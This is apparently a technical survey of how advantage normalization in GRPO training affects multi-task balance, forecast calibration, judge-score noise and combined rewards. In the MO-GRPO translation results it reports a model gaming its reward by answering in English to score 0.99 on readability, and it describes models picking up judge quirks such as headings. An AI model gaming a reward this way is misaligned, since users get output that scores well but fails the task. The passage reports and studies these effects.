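In supervised learning, methods that protect the weakest task usually give more weight to the task with the highest loss. This does not work with GRPO, because its loss can be zero both when every answer in a group is wrong and when every answer is correct. Even when a group has both correct and wrong answers, the loss just before an update is zero apart from the penalty for drifting, whatever the success rate. The old and new probabilities are still the same at that point, so the rest of the loss is an average of advantages that add up to zero.

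Ramesh and colleagues use the average reward instead. At first they looked only at the reward, but the weights then rushed to whichever task was currently worst. One task, Countdown, received almost no weight for long stretches. They fixed this by adding each task's recent improvement to the signal:

sₖ = Iₖ + λJₖ

ξₖ ← ξₖ − β · zₖ · (sₖ − s̄)

Task k has average reward Jₖ and weight zₖ, and Iₖ is the change in its GRPO objective after the latest update. The weighted average of s over all tasks is s̄. The softmax function turns the scores ξ into positive weights that add up to 1. Increasing λ shifts emphasis from slow improvement to low rewards. The constant β is a step size.

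Suppose three tasks have equal weights, rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and improvements of 0.02, 0 and 0.01. With λ = 0.2, their signals are 0.16, 0.10 and 0.07, which average 0.11. A step with β = 10 changes the weights from 33% each to about 28%, 34% and 38%. The second task gains weight even though its reward is average, because it has stopped improving.

The rule compares raw rewards across tasks, so a given reward must mean the same thing in every task. In their main experiments, Ramesh and colleagues gave every task the same rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 that Wu and colleagues used. If one task used a scale from 0 to 10, it would look far more successful than the rest, and the rule would lower its weight. If a task were impossible, its reward and improvement would both stay low, so the rule would keep raising its weight without any benefit.

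### Restoring the intended shares

The weights only have the intended effect if the filtered batch matches them. MT-GRPO's sampler first sets a target number of useful groups for each task. It then oversamples tasks with many silent groups, by a factor of

1 / (1 − silent share), up to a maximum of 5

In the example where 10% of mathematics groups and 70% of logic groups are silent, the factors are 1.11 and 3.33, so the sampler draws 25% of its prompts from mathematics and 75% from logic. If a task still has too few useful groups, the sampler draws more prompts, up to a fixed number of rounds.

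Ramesh and colleagues removed the target numbers but still discarded silent groups and resampled. ARC, a task with many silent groups, then had an average weight of 63% but made up only 36% of the filtered batch. With the full sampler, its weight and batch share were both 43%, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.8%.

### Three experiments with MT-GRPO

In their first experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC, in which the model has to infer a rule from examples. They also tested the two parts of their method separately.

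| Method | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Ratio-preserving sampler with equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

The full method, with λ = 0.25, reached a worst-task accuracy of 58.8%, and its average accuracy was no lower than that of the standard methods. Using adaptive weights alone improved worst-task accuracy but lowered average accuracy by 8 points. This approach gave ARC a weight of about 80%, but ARC supplied only about 45% of the useful groups.

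Most of the improvement over GRPO did not require adaptive weights. DAPO, which discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward but does not control each task's share, raised worst-task accuracy by 22 points. It also relaxes the clipping of probability ratios, so filtering may not account for the whole gain. The test had 200 questions per task, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 2-point difference between DAPO and the sampler with equal weights is weak evidence that either is better.

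MT-GRPO took about 10% longer per step than DAPO because it generated more answers. But with λ = 0.2, it took 39 hours to reach a worst-task accuracy of 50%, while DAPO took 98 hours.

In the second experiment, the same model learned easy, medium and hard versions of the three tasks. With λ = 1.2, the worst-task accuracy was 46.3%, about 16 points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO. However, average accuracy fell as λ increased. With λ at 0.1 or 0.3, the model did better than with DAPO on hard tasks but worse on easy ones.

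Ramesh and colleagues also trained on the three kinds of task one after another, for 240 steps each, in two different orders with both GRPO and DAPO. The best of these four runs had a worst-task accuracy of 41.1%, about the same as mixed training with DAPO. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell when training moved on, by an amount that depended on the order. Mixing the tasks was therefore clearly better than sequential training for the worst task only when the method also controlled the balance between tasks.

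The third experiment used a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on MATH, ARC, and chemistry and physics questions. After 150 steps, the worst-task accuracy was 15.0% with GRPO and 25.0% with DAPO. MT-GRPO reached 33.1% with λ = 0.05 and 37.6% with λ = 0.2, but the higher setting again lowered the average. A program could check the answers to all these tasks. The method may be less reliable with learned reward models, whose scores are harder to compare across tasks.

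### Correcting the gradients directly

MT-GRPO changes how much data each task supplies, but it does not measure or equalize gradient norms. Methods from multi-task learning modify the gradients directly. The best known, PCGrad, often called gradient surgery, treats two tasks' gradients as conflicting if their dot product is negative, because a small step that improves one task then makes the other worse. If they conflict, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, then adds up the results.

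Suppose a game has the gradient (10, 0) and a puzzle has (−1, 1). Their dot product is −10, so the gradients conflict. PCGrad changes the game's gradient to (5, 5) and the puzzle's to (0, 1). The table shows the dot product of each update with each task's original gradient, which is proportional to the immediate improvement in that task.

| Method | Update | Effect on the game | Effect on the puzzle |
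|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | (9, 1) | 90 | −8 |
| PCGrad | (5, 6) | 50 | 1 |
| PCGrad, with both adjusted gradients scaled to length 1 | (0.71, 1.71) | 7.1 | 1 |

PCGrad stops the game from harming the puzzle, but the game still improves 50 times as fast. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a paper on networks that solve physics equations, proves that the ratio of the two rates of improvement equals the ratio of the squared gradient norms, here 100 to 2. Scaling the adjusted gradients to the same length reduces the ratio of the rates to that of the unsquared norms, about 7 to 1. Gradient surgery alone therefore works poorly when a task dominates because its gradients are large.

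Researchers tested gradient surgery on language models in 2026, with mixed results. Cai and colleagues applied PCGrad separately to each module of the network, such as an attention layer, so that a conflict in one module would not alter the gradients in others. They trained on mathematics and chat. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, later tested the same method on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. The two teams used different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row.

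| Model | Tested by | Ordinary mixed training | Surgery by module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cai and colleagues | 25.9 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Cai and colleagues | 40.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Lin and colleagues | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Lin and colleagues | 35.1 | 32.7 |

In Cai and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit was in chat. Applying PCGrad to the whole network did almost as well, with averages of 30.1 and 44.2. Normalizing advantages separately for each task, which they tested only on Qwen, raised the average by just 1.5 points, to 41.9. This suggests that conflicts between gradients mattered in that mixture, as well as the scale of the advantages.

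The drop on Qwen3-8B-Base came entirely from code, where the score fell from 21.2 to 8.8 while the other three domains improved slightly. A small penalty for drifting from the original model did better than surgery on Qwen3-8B-Base, with an average of 37.0. It is therefore worth checking each task's score as well as the average when using surgery.

It is also unclear how often gradients conflict. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that GRPO gradients from different tasks are nearly orthogonal, because subtracting the group's mean removes much of what the answers have in common, but Cai and colleagues found frequent conflicts between mathematics and chat. Both can be true of the same network, since Lin and colleagues found that strong agreement in some modules can cancel strong conflict in others.

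Even an accurate measurement of gradient conflict may not predict how much one task's update harms another task. Lin and colleagues updated Qwen3-4B on mathematics and then on chat, and repeated this with different prompts. The angle between the two gradients was a poor predictor of how much the chat update damaged mathematics. A better predictor was how far the chat update raised the probabilities of tokens that the mathematics update had just lowered, but the correlation was only 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69).

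They built a training method on this finding. At each step, it gives one domain a larger weight and discourages such reversals in that domain. It had the highest averages in their comparison, 48.2 on the larger model and 37.4 on the smaller one, though the latter was only 0.4 points higher than with the simple drift penalty.

*GAC* (2026) compares PCGrad with three other gradient methods, MGDA, CAGrad and Nash-MTL, on language models. This test is less relevant because it uses the methods to combine supervised learning with reinforcement learning, not to balance tasks.

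Multiplying all of a task's normalized advantages by a constant multiplies its policy gradient by the same constant, so correcting only the gradient's size does not require gradient surgery. If Arithmetic's gradient is 5.7 times as long as the other tasks' gradients, a weight of 1 / 5.7 ≈ 0.18 makes their lengths equal. The weight needs regular updates because gradients change during training. It should also have an upper limit, because scaling up the tiny gradient of a mastered task would mostly amplify noise, which can also happen with PopArt.

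## Behaviours that change when advantages are normalized

Even when no task dominates a run, normalization can change which answers a model learns to give. It can make the model's forecasts overconfident, turn a judge's slight preferences into strong habits in the model, and lead the model to neglect one goal in favor of another when a reward combines several.

### Overconfident forecasts

Suppose a model has to state the probability that an event will happen, and the training data records only whether it did. A common reward is the log score of the prediction p̂:

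event happens: r = ln p̂

event does not happen: r = ln(1 − p̂)

The log score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so predicting the true probability gives the highest average reward. If the true probability is 0.70, the average reward is −0.61 for a prediction of 0.70, −0.68 for 0.85 and −1.39 for 0.99.

GRPO scores all the predictions in a group against the same outcome, so the standard deviation it divides by depends on that outcome. For example, if a group's predictions are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.058 if the event happens and 0.138 if it doesn't. The last two columns of the table average over both outcomes, assuming the event's true probability is 0.70.

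| Prediction | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average with division | Average without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −1.24 | +1.19 | −0.51 | −0.0016 |
| 0.70 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.0040 |
| 0.75 | +1.21 | −1.26 | +0.47 | −0.0024 |

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation gives the highest prediction, by a wide margin, the highest average advantage, which the true probability would have without the division. The log score normally discourages overconfidence by heavily penalizing a high prediction when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the larger standard deviation in that case removes that heavy penalty.

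Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived an approximate formula for the average advantage in large groups. If p is the true probability, and we leave out the small constant ε, it is

p · (r₁ − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r₀ − μ₀) / σ₀

Here r₁ is the prediction's reward if the event happens, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward across the model's predictions. If the event doesn't happen, the corresponding quantities are r₀, μ₀ and σ₀.

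The formula shows where a model ends up once its predictions cluster tightly around some value m, with a small spread s. The slope of ln p̂ at m is 1/m, so σ₁ ≈ s/m, and in the same way σ₀ ≈ s/(1 − m). Dividing by them multiplies the weight of one outcome by m and the weight of the other by 1 − m. The update then pulls the predictions towards

p · m / (p · m + (1 − p)(1 − m))

instead of towards p. With p = 0.70 and m = 0.70, this target is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845. When the predictions reach 0.845, the target has moved to 0.927, and after that to 0.967. Each step multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the predictions keep moving until they reach the highest value the model can state. If the true probability is below 0.5, they fall to the lowest value in the same way.

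### Tests on synthetic data and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 made-up questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of positive answers. The model was a table of adjustable numbers used to select a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. With GRPO, its predictions became 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 0.5, as the calculation implies.

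They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from real experiments with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. The model had to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. The test questions were about genes that researchers had not turned down in the experiments used for training.

The comparison included PPO and RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group without rescaling the result. Bereket and Leskovec measured calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between predicted probability and actual frequency. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case receives a higher prediction than a random negative one.

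| Method | Synthetic: calibration error | Synthetic: AUROC | Synthetic: accuracy | CRISPR: calibration error | CRISPR: AUROC | CRISPR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly differs because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls. In the synthetic test, a model that always predicts 0.01 or 0.99 can reach the best possible accuracy, which averages 75% when the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its calibration error would be about 0.24, almost exactly the value for GRPO. AUROC falls because such a model gives the same prediction to events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9.

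The size of the CRISPR gap depends partly on when training stopped. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four models at the step where the other three reached their best validation reward. GRPO's validation reward had started to fall much earlier, so an earlier stop would probably have given a smaller gap. They also calculated that the bias is negligible while a model's predictions are spread evenly over the range, because σ₁ and σ₀ are then equal. A short trial run may therefore look well calibrated.

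### When the shift goes the other way

With more than two possible outcomes, division does not always cause overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, proved that in very large groups it replaces the true probability q of each outcome k with a value proportional to

q(k) / (σₖ + ε)

where σₖ is the spread of the model's scores when outcome k occurs. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If their spreads are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the update aims at about 70%, 21% and 9%, which is too confident. If the spreads are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it aims at 32%, 29% and 39%, so the least likely outcome becomes the favourite. Only equal spreads leave the target unchanged. The proof assumes that all predictions in a group use the same evidence.

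In their experiments, the shift was towards overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search a news archive and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They compared runs with and without the division, using either the log score or the negative Brier score as the reward. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better.

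| Reward in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without | Unusable forecasts with division | Unusable forecasts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

Unusable forecasts receive the worst possible score, 2, which explains about half of the gap in the first row. The second row is better evidence because both runs produced few unusable forecasts. With the log reward, training with the division produced worse forecasts than the untrained model, which scored 0.731. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either comparison. Ye and colleagues attribute most of the damage to probabilities that no longer matched actual frequencies, and less of it to the model becoming worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their confidence intervals account for variation between questions,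 but not between training runs.

### Correcting and detecting miscalibration

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. Both teams proved that the average update then points in the right direction but is slightly too short, at 1 − 1/G times the correct length for groups of size G. This result assumes that an answer's reward does not depend on the other answers in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that when it does, as with a diversity bonus, subtracting the mean changes the objective.

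Dividing by a number that is the same for both outcomes is also safe in principle. The spread across a whole batch or task roughly meets this condition, because it covers many questions with different outcomes.

Switching to the Brier score does not help. For predictions clustered around m, its spreads are 2s(1 − m) if the event happens and 2sm if it doesn't, and these lead to the same target as the log score.

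Clipping the rewards would make this worse. If the log score cannot fall below −1, a prediction of 0.99 for an event with a true probability of 0.70 scores 0.7 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × (−1) ≈ −0.31 on average, while the honest prediction of 0.70 scores −0.55. Even a much lower limit has some effect. Ye and colleagues treated probabilities below 0.001 as 0.001 when computing the log score, and show that a model then gains by reporting 0 for events rarer than that.

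Plotting predicted probabilities against actual frequencies on held-out questions can reveal overconfidence, which accuracy alone cannot. If a model gives 200 events a probability of 99% and only 150 of them happen, it is overconfident by 24 percentage points. During training, a log or Brier score that gets worse while accuracy stays level is an early warning.

An engineer can check whether the division is responsible by taking the groups with an average prediction above 0.5 and comparing the spread of rewards by outcome. If the spread is clearly larger when the event does not happen, the division is raising the predictions.

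### Small differences between graded answers

Dividing by the group's spread is also a problem when the reward is a grade, such as a score from a language model judge. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gaps in the first group are ten times as large, but both groups get the same advantages after division. Their method subtracts the mean and multiplies by 6 instead of dividing by the spread.

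| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages with division | Advantages with a fixed factor of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.41 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −3, 0, +3 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.041 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −0.3, 0, +0.3 |

Normalization can give a small reward gap the same advantages as a large one, which matters most when a judge has a slight but consistent preference that is irrelevant to quality. If the judge gives 0.81 to answers with headings and 0.80 to equally good answers without them on many prompts, the model learns to use headings everywhere.

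With right-or-wrong rewards, a group of eight with at least one correct and one wrong answer has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so dividing by it cannot enlarge a trivial difference.

Dividing by a group's standard deviation also magnifies random errors in the scores, especially when the answers are nearly equal in quality. Suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 when it grades the same answer repeatedly. If the true quality of the answers in a group has a standard deviation of 0.4, noise accounts for 1% of the variance in their scores. If the true standard deviation is 0.03, noise accounts for 64%. After division, both groups have the same total influence on what the model learns, even though most of the variance in the second group is noise.

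### The evidence for a fixed factor

Weng and colleagues trained models on writing, instruction following and decision support. Their reward averages up to three scores: how well an answer meets criteria written for that prompt, a judge's overall grade, and the share of checkable requirements, such as length limits, that the answer meets.

One diagnostic experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B compared dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation with using a fixed factor of 6, keeping the other settings the same. Both versions improved at a similar rate at first. Later, the fixed-factor version improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on a test of instruction following.

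The timing fits the explanation, because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to become more alike as it improves, which makes near-ties more common. But the evidence is limited, because Weng and colleagues published only smoothed curves for this comparison and used a different judge from the one in their main experiments. The fixed factor also changes the size of the updates. It gives larger advantages than dividing by the group's standard deviation when that deviation is above 1/6 (about 0.17), and smaller ones when it is below.

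A fixed factor has to suit the scale of the reward, and it works here because the combined reward always lies between 0 and 1. When tasks use different scales, a separate divisor for each task has the same benefit. Another option is to raise ε, the constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation. With ε = 0.1, the largest advantages in the two example groups become 0.98 and 0.36. A larger ε keeps some of the adjustment for spread but limits how much it can magnify differences between nearly equal rewards.

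Small differences in reward can also be real. If the reward is the exact fraction of tests that a program passes, the gap between 0.45 and 0.55 is worth learning from. Grading the same answers several times shows how reliable such gaps are. Weng and colleagues took 16 answers to each of 100 prompts and graded them ten times. An answer's advantage changed sign between gradings 18.6% of the time when the grading left out the checkable requirements, and 11.8% of the time when it included them. They chose prompts where the answers differed in how many requirements they met, so the rates could be different on other prompts.

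If grading the same answer repeatedly produces a spread of scores similar to the usual spread within groups, dividing by the group's spread is probably magnifying noise. An engineer can check what the model is learning from that noise by comparing the answers with the highest and lowest advantages in groups with a very small spread. A consistent difference in length, headings or tone suggests that the model is learning a habit.

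### Several rewards added together

Designers often want an answer to be correct, short and well formatted, so they give each goal its own reward and add the rewards together. GRPO then normalizes the total. *GDPO* uses an example with two answers and two rewards of 0 or 1 to show what is lost by normalizing the total.

| Total rewards | Dividing the total by its spread | Subtracting the mean only | Normalizing each reward separately |
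|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |

In the second row, one answer meets both goals and the other meets neither, but GRPO gives the better answer no more credit than if it had met only one. Normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results preserves the difference between meeting one goal and meeting both.

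GDPO first normalizes each reward within the group and adds up the resulting advantages, with weights if some goals matter more. It then subtracts the mean of these sums across the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Without this second step, training sometimes failed.

Normalizing each reward separately can still give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. Suppose three answers each have a total reward of 1, two because they are correct but too long and one because it is short but wrong. The correctness rewards of 1, 1 and 0 become +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the length rewards of 0, 0 and 1 become −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. With equal weights, these add up to zero for every answer, although *GDPO* suggests that its method would give such a group non-zero advantages. Weighting correctness more than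 length gives the correct answers a higher advantage than the wrong one.

### The reward with the largest spread

Adding rewards before normalizing also gives the reward that varies most the most influence over the advantages. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26 ≈ 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding, as in GDPO's first stage, which makes both correlations 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

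They tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. Readability varied more between answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B. For the last column, another language model compared each translation with the untrained model's on both accuracy and readability.

| Method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the untrained model |
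|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO, no division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not solve the problem, because the reward with the larger spread already dominates the total before the division. In translation into Chinese, the same model scored 28.3% without the division, which was worse than the 33.2% it scored with it.

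The damage varied between models. Sarashina also lost accuracy under GRPO, but the judge still preferred its translations to those of its untrained version 66% of the time. MO-GRPO had the highest preference rate in all five combinations of model and language.

A reward can have a large spread and still be uninformative. In a simpler test by Ichihara and colleagues, each of 50 possible actions had three rewards with very different amounts of random noise. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, because the noisiest one dominated the total. Normalizing each reward separately worked better, but it still gave the noisiest reward as much influence as the others, so a reward that is mostly noise also needs a lower weight.

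### Tests of GDPO

*GDPO* compares its method with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. In the tool-use task, a model had to call software tools with the right arguments and in the right format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
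| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

*GDPO* attributes the complete failure on format to unstable training, but the reward ranges suggest a more specific cause. When all answers in a group make equally bad tool calls and half have the right format, the totals differ by 1. When half the calls are perfect and half are completely wrong, the totals differ by 6. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups advantages of ±1. Without that division, the advantages are ±0.5 and ±3, so the groups from which the model could learn the format have only a sixth as much influence as the others.

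In mathematics, the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, the trained models kept to the limit far more often than before, but none became more accurate:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: GDPO | Too long: untrained | Too long: GRPO | Too long: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
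| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO on these problems. On easier benchmarks the two methods were often within a point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

With both GDPO and GRPO, the smallest model learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7B model exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this condition, GDPO raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. GRPO reached 53.3%, with 29.2% too long.

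In the first programming comparison, the only rewards were for passing tests and for keeping correct programs short. GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When a third reward was added for code that runs without errors, this lead nearly disappeared, but GDPO did better on the other two goals. On CodeContests, both methods passed 65.6% of tests, while GDPO produced fewer programs with errors (2.5% against 3.9%) and fewer that were too long (15.8% against 19.3%).

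### What separate normalization changes

Normalizing rewards separately also changes the trade-off between goals. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and one of those two is the only answer that is too long.

| Answer | Total reward | GRPO | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | +2.65 | +2.11 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | −0.38 | −0.91 |
| Short but wrong (six answers) | 1 | −0.38 | −0.20 |

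The correct but long answer now has the lowest advantage, below even the wrong answers, because it was the only one in the group over the limit and division magnifies rare failures. If half of the answers had been too long, it would have ranked above the short but wrong ones. Even with fixed weights, the balance between goals depends on how often the model currently meets each one. Giving the length reward only to correct answers prevents this reversal, because a wrong answer then gets no reward for being short.

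An engineer can check whether one reward dominates training by plotting each reward separately, since the total can rise while one of them falls. The engineer can also measure each reward's correlation with the final advantage within groups. If three uncorrelated rewards have equal influence, each correlation should be about 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. Values of 0.98, 0.15 and 0.10 would mean the model is learning almost entirely from the first reward. Another check is to compare the average advantages of answers that meet different goals, such as correct but long answers and short but wrong ones.

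### When one run needs more than one rule

These problems call for different remedies, so a single rule may not suit every task in a run. In a mathematics task with right-or-wrong rewards, all answers to a prompt share one divisor, and the correct answer is the same each time the prompt appears, so division changes how much the prompt counts but not which answer is best. In a forecasting task, the same question can have either outcome, and the divisor depends on the outcome, so division changes which prediction is best.

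A run that mixes mathematics and forecasting could divide by each group's standard deviation in mathematics, where this has sometimes improved accuracy, and use one divisor for all forecasts. With no divisor, forecasts would have little influence. In the group with predictions of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, the advantages would have a standard deviation of 0.058 or 0.138, depending on the outcome, compared with 1 for a normalized mathematics group. Dividing all forecasting advantages by 0.09, the root of the average variance within such groups, raises these to 0.65 and 1.53. The true probability still has the highest average advantage, because the divisor is the same for both outcomes.

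Neither Bereket and Leskovec nor Ye and colleagues trained on such a mixture, so this recommendation is based on the mathematics of the updates. The training software also needs a label for each prompt that describes how the reward arises, not just the subject. A medical dataset, for example, may contain both questions with a fixed answer and predictions of whether a patient will recover, and only the predictions need a divisor that does not depend on the outcome.
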